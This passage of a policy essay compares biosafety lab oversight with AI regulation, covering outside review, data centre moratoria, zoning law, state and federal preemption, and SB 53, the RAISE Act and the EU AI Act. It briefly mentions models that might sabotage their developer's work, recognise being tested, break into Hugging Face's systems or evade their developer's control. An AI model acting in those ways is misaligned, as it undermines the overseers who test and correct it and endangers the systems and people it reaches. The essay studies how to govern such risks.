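Outside inspectors are also valuable to laboratories. In Kansas, they kept select agents out of the faulty rooms. Similar outside review has begun in AI. METR (2026) read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, and found weaknesses in its reasoning. It thought the safety tests might be less reliable than they looked because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Amodei has proposed legislation that would go further, requiring audits and "embedded evaluators",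 outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

METR could criticise the report but, unlike the select agent inspectors, could not stop the work. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

Critics of the comparison have a stronger case on classification. Microbiologists broadly agree about which pathogens belong at BSL-4, but AI developers have no agreed scale. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, tentatively suggested basing the levels on numerical risk, with the threshold for ASL-4 a hundred times higher than the one for ASL-3. Such a scale would be hard to apply. The two official risk estimates for the Kansas laboratory would be more than a whole level apart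 on it.

AI also has no equivalent to a laboratory's fixed list of agents. NIH spent years studying thirteen pathogens for Boston, and those pathogens will still exist when the building closes. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and its successor ten weeks apart. Even a list of models would not be enough, because the hazard depends on how a company sets up each model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The two differ only in the safeguards around them, unlike a weakened vaccine strain, which differs biologically from the virulent one.

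The comparison fits worst when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Published virus genomes are a partial equivalent in biology, since skilled scientists can rebuild some viruses from them, but most people could not. Anyone with suitable computers can run a published model and try to remove its safeguards. Open models also have defensive uses: Hugging Face used its own to investigate the July intrusion, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender". OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of those that broke into Hugging Face, and better sandboxes at OpenAI would not contain these other models.

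## Can local decisions about AI data centres control a worldwide risk?

A town can refuse a data centre more easily than any other part of an AI system, and in 2026 hundreds of American communities tried to. Most were concerned about electricity bills, water supply or noise. Their restrictions have delayed little construction so far, and a developer that one town rejects can train the same system in another.

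### How widespread is the opposition?

Communities usually fight data centres with a moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects while officials write permanent rules. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, found 222 enacted or proposed moratoria on energy and computing projects by April 2026, about 207 of which covered data centres. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, report that communities passed 173 data centre moratoria in June, compared with eight in June 2025, and put the total at more than 300 by the end of October. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites more than 530 local laws, a higher figure because it includes permanent bans and other restrictions.

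Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3. They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, and rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Most of these votes took place where a dispute had already started, so they overstate opposition nationwide. But a Gallup poll in March found that seven in ten people opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026).

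New York has gone furthest in restricting data centres. In June its legislature passed a one-year pause on those that would draw more than 20 megawatts. In July Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower order that stopped state environmental permits for those above 50 megawatts. She said that data centres threatened to raise utility bills and deplete natural resources (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The state will use the year to study their effects on energy demand, water and air. The order exempts hospitals, research centres and educational institutions, so a university could still train a dangerous AI system in a large new data centre. The order would deny a company a permit for a data centre of that size even if it only stored photographs.

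Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium on data centres, which lasted two weeks. A developer sued the county for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning power. The commissioners withdrew the moratorium, and the developer dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client guide from the law firm WilmerHale.

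People in Superior, Wisconsin, were worried about a $2 billion data centre that Google had proposed in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, and the city adopted a one-year moratorium (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Superior can keep a similar project off its own land, but it has no vote in Hermantown.

### Do the objectors fear AI?

Residents usually raise concerns about water, electricity rates, noise, property values, and large public subsidies for few permanent jobs, according to Bommarito. A very large data centre may employ only 50 to 150 people once it is running. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) lists similar worries among voters, along with the amount of land the buildings take up. Some officials mainly want more time to decide. The council president of Merrillville, Indiana, told Fortune (2026) that his town hoped to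 learn from a project next door before deciding what to allow.

Neither list mentions AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape human control. Nobody seems to have counted how often objectors raise these dangers, but they are evidently not the main complaint. People may voice these fears more in private than at hearings, because someone who fears AI and wants to stop a building has good reason to talk instead about water, which the board can act on.

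One campaign uses data centre construction as leverage over AI itself. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop new data centres nationwide until there is a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. The bill has not become law. A national pause would prevent developers from moving to another state, but they could still build abroad or train new systems in existing data centres.

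Critics think pauses aim at the wrong thing. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that a ban doesn't reduce demand for computing, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere". Brookings accepts that the public's concerns are genuine but holds that moratoria cannot replace oversight. The relocation argument is stronger against a single town's ban than against a national one. Brookings's argument partly supports Sanders's bill, which would end the pause once Congress provided the oversight.

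### May a board refuse a building because of what it computes?

Local governments regulate land use under the police power, a state's general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. They have only as much of this power as the state has given them. Courts usually uphold a zoning rule if its merits are "fairly debatable", a test from a 1926 Supreme Court case. A board deciding on a single building has less freedom because it normally has to apply the standards already in its ordinance.

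| Ground for objecting | Who usually decides | Can it stop the building? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, size, distance from homes | City or county | Yes |
| Water | City, county or water utility | Often, with evidence of a shortage |
| Electricity supply and prices | Utility and state commission | Sometimes, but more often it changes the price |
| Tax breaks | City, county or state | Only if the developer needs them |
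| What the computers calculate | No clear authority | Doubtful, unless it affects local conditions |

Utility regulators mostly look at how much power a customer uses. Michigan's commission approved special terms for customers above 100 megawatts, including 15-year contracts and a minimum bill of 80 per cent of the contracted demand. The charges do not depend on whether a customer's computers are designing a virus or forecasting the weather.

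Governments have singled out one kind of computing before. In 2022 New York paused new cryptocurrency mines that ran on carbon-based fuel and used "proof of work", a method in which computers race to solve puzzles. Many local moratoria also cover cryptocurrency mining. In those cases the type of computing was a good guide to the pollution, noise or electricity demand that neighbours could expect, but training a dangerous AI system makes no more noise than training a harmless one of the same size.

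A board could argue that its residents would be among the victims of an AI disaster, so preventing one is part of protecting local welfare. The developer would reply that refusing the building does not protect residents, because the system could run somewhere else. American courts do not seem to have settled this question for AI. Emergency moratoria would be especially hard to defend on such grounds in California, where they require a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. A developer is already challenging Imperial County's moratorium under that rule. The law firm WilmerHale expects other developers to try constitutional arguments too, including free speech.

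The stated reason for a refusal can decide whether courts uphold it. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear power stations for economic reasons, but said a state could not block them over radiation safety, which Congress had reserved for federal regulators. No comparable federal law covers AI safety, but California's AI safety law, SB 53, overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how leading AI developers manage catastrophic risk. A California city can limit a data centre's noise, but it probably could not make a permit depend on its own safety test of the AI inside.

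Environmental review would not easily solve this problem. Boston residents used it to force a study of contagion. But federal reviews became narrower in 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency approving a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil wells and refineries the railway would serve. A customer's use of rented computers seems at least as remote from the data centre as the refineries were from the railway.

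### Can higher governments overrule a refusal?

States can override local decisions on data centres, and some do. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that stops counties and cities from enforcing their own rules on data centres and exempts certified projects from local zoning and noise ordinances. Pennsylvania and Virginia do not allow any local moratoria, according to Bommarito. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, worked around the ban by requiring a special approval for each new project.

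The federal government has mostly tried to make building easier. In July 2025 President Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres and told agencies to offer federal land, where local zoning has much less force. That December he ordered officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but leave alone those on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. If Congress passed such a law, states could keep their say over data centre construction but lose much of their power to regulate AI itself, which matters more to anyone worried about a worldwide risk.

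### How easily can computing move?

Local moratoria have so far delayed few data centres. In October the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoria, but that only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be delayed. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported that the bans tended not to apply to a project's site, permit or timeline. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027, or about 2.3 gigawatts every three weeks.

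A state can restrict data centre construction more than a town can. Texas stopped issuing certain environmental permits in September while its grid operator audited planned projects and another agency reviewed their water use. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expected the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2028, close to 30 per cent of it in Texas. They called a long freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. The grid operator planned to report on December 10, but that alone would not restart permitting.

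Computing jobs can move much faster than the buildings that house them. A data centre needs land, chips and a great deal of electricity, and it cannot be moved once construction has begun. But it can be built in many more places than a pathogen laboratory, because it does not need a medical school or veterinary college nearby. In *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, Tilton (2026) reports that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while most new facilities are going to rural ones. Once data centres are built, a developer can move a training job between them over a network without a new permit.

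Laboratory work may become safer or more dangerous when a local refusal displaces it, and the same is true of AI. A town that refuses a data centre cannot control whether the project moves to a country where model weights are easier to steal, which raises the worldwide risk, or to a state with better oversight, which lowers it.

Even if local refusals caused a shortage of computing power, the most dangerous work might continue unchanged, because developers choose what to cut. Suppose a company expected to have 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, planned to use 2 of them to train its most capable system, and lost 1 to local refusals. It could still train the system as planned and serve fewer customers. A shortage large enough to affect every use would slow the training, but also medical research and work on defences against AI attacks.

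### What could AI rules borrow from the laboratories?

Three laws come closest to doing for AI what the reviews did for the laboratories. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based, with extra duties for the most capable. None of the three makes permission for a data centre depend on the safety of the AI inside.

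### Holding back money until an independent review

Congress withheld construction money for the Kansas laboratory until outside scientists had reviewed its risks. Private investors pay for most AI construction, so legislatures have less money to withhold, but they control tax breaks. In November, voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers of very large data centres to provide financial guarantees to qualify for certain tax incentives. A state could similarly require an independent safety review for its tax breaks.

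A developer would probably take the threat of losing a sales tax exemption seriously. Exempting $10 billion of computers from a 6 per cent sales tax is worth $600 million, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The threat would be weaker if the data centre's owner rents the computers to an AI company and cannot make that company accept a review, or if another state offers the same tax break without conditions.

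California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by reporting that none did. In Europe, companies that sign the EU AI Act's voluntary code of practice promise outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Nothing in either place has to wait for the evaluator's report. Texas already makes permits wait for a review, but that review covers electricity and water.

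A legislature copying the Kansas condition should also require the reviewers to be satisfied, which Congress did not do.

### A worst case that includes spreading harm

The Massachusetts court rejected Boston University's first study because its worst case involved a disease that does not pass between people. The closest equivalent to such spread for AI is in the EU Act's definition of "systemic risk", which covers serious harm that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model to the many products and companies that depend on it. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping to make a weapon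 or by evading its developer's control.

Neither law requires the analysis the court wanted, which would assume that the safeguards fail and trace how far the harm could spread. For an AI agent that breaks into computers, the analyst would estimate how many systems it could reach before anyone noticed. If it started with one system and the number doubled every hour, it would be in about a thousand after ten hours. The result depends heavily on how quickly the developer detects the intrusion, so the exercise would show whether the developer's monitoring is fast enough.

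Justice Cordy worried that a duty to study every remote disaster would have no limit, and AI developers could raise the same objection. A regulator could answer it by naming a few scenarios that every developer must analyse. That would also let outsiders compare developers, which is difficult while each company chooses its own scenarios.

### Permission for the activity as well as the building

Boston's health commission approves certain research projects as well as the rooms where they take place. No similar permit exists for AI. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ calculations in training, or of learning that it will. The developer does not have to wait for approval, though the Commission can later restrict the model or order a recall. Because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market,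 it may also not cover accidents like the intrusions of summer 2026. California's SB 53 fills some of that gap by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The United States briefly collected information on both buildings and activities. An October 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, along with the location and capacity of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

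Limits on electricity are a poor substitute for limits on computation. Several Ohio towns voted in November to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A building just under that limit could power nearly 18,000 chips that each use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what good chips achieved in 2023, together they could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in California's SB 53 in about five months. Newer chips would be faster, and a developer could link several such buildings. A limit that suits the local grid therefore permits work that California considers potentially catastrophic.

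Few towns could judge an AI system themselves. It would be more practical to copy the federal registration of select agents. The most dangerous training runs would need approval from a national body, and the data centre's owner would have to check for that approval before renting out its computers. The town could make this check a condition of the permit, if its state allowed that. But the United States does not have such a national body and would have to create one first.

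### Assumptions that outsiders can check

The scientists who reviewed the Kansas study could object to the assumed failure rate for masks because DHS had shown them the number and its source. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety framework and a summary of their risk assessment for each new frontier model. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. In Europe, developers give the Commission more detailed information, most of which the public does not see.

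A summary usually gives the conclusion without the data behind it. To check a claim that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, an outsider would need to know how many tests the developer ran, how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers, and how often the safeguards failed. The developer would also have to show how the conclusion would change if one of its assumptions were wrong, which DHS mostly failed to do for the Kansas laboratory.

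Publishing some of this would help attackers. Independent reviewers could read the full version and publish their conclusions, as long as the developer did not choose them. Secrecy about electricity and water use is harder to justify. Brookings notes that estimates of data centres' environmental impact vary greatly because analysts lack the companies' data. Amazon and Google have started to drop the non-disclosure agreements for their projects, according to Barkin and colleagues, so local pressure can change what companies reveal.

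### Should one state set the terms for everyone?

People elsewhere can reasonably object when one state or town slows a technology that might help them. Patients in Ohio, for example, have no vote on what New York decides. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican who ran against Hochul for governor, objected instead that a community that wanted a data centre should be free to have one, and that a statewide pause would make New York "less competitive with other states".

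Both objections apply more strongly to refusing a data centre than to requiring a developer to publish safety information. If California makes a developer publish its safety framework, people in London can read it too, and they pay only any amount that compliance adds to the price of AI. States have some legal room to impose such requirements. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

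Many different sets of terms could burden developers even if each is reasonable. New York reduced this problem by modelling its law closely on California's, though some details differ. For example, developers have 15 days to report most serious safety incidents in California and 72 hours in New York. A good federal law would be simpler and cover the whole country, but a weak one that overrode state laws would leave outsiders with less protection than California gives them now.

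Rules that depend on where a company sells are also harder to escape by relocating than rules about where it builds. A developer can avoid a ban in Ohio by building in Indiana, but it cannot avoid the EU Act by moving its computers while it still offers its models in Europe. This advantage disappears if the developer leaves the European market or keeps a dangerous model for its own use. In those cases, the government where the developer works has to act, and most of the people it protects will live elsewhere.
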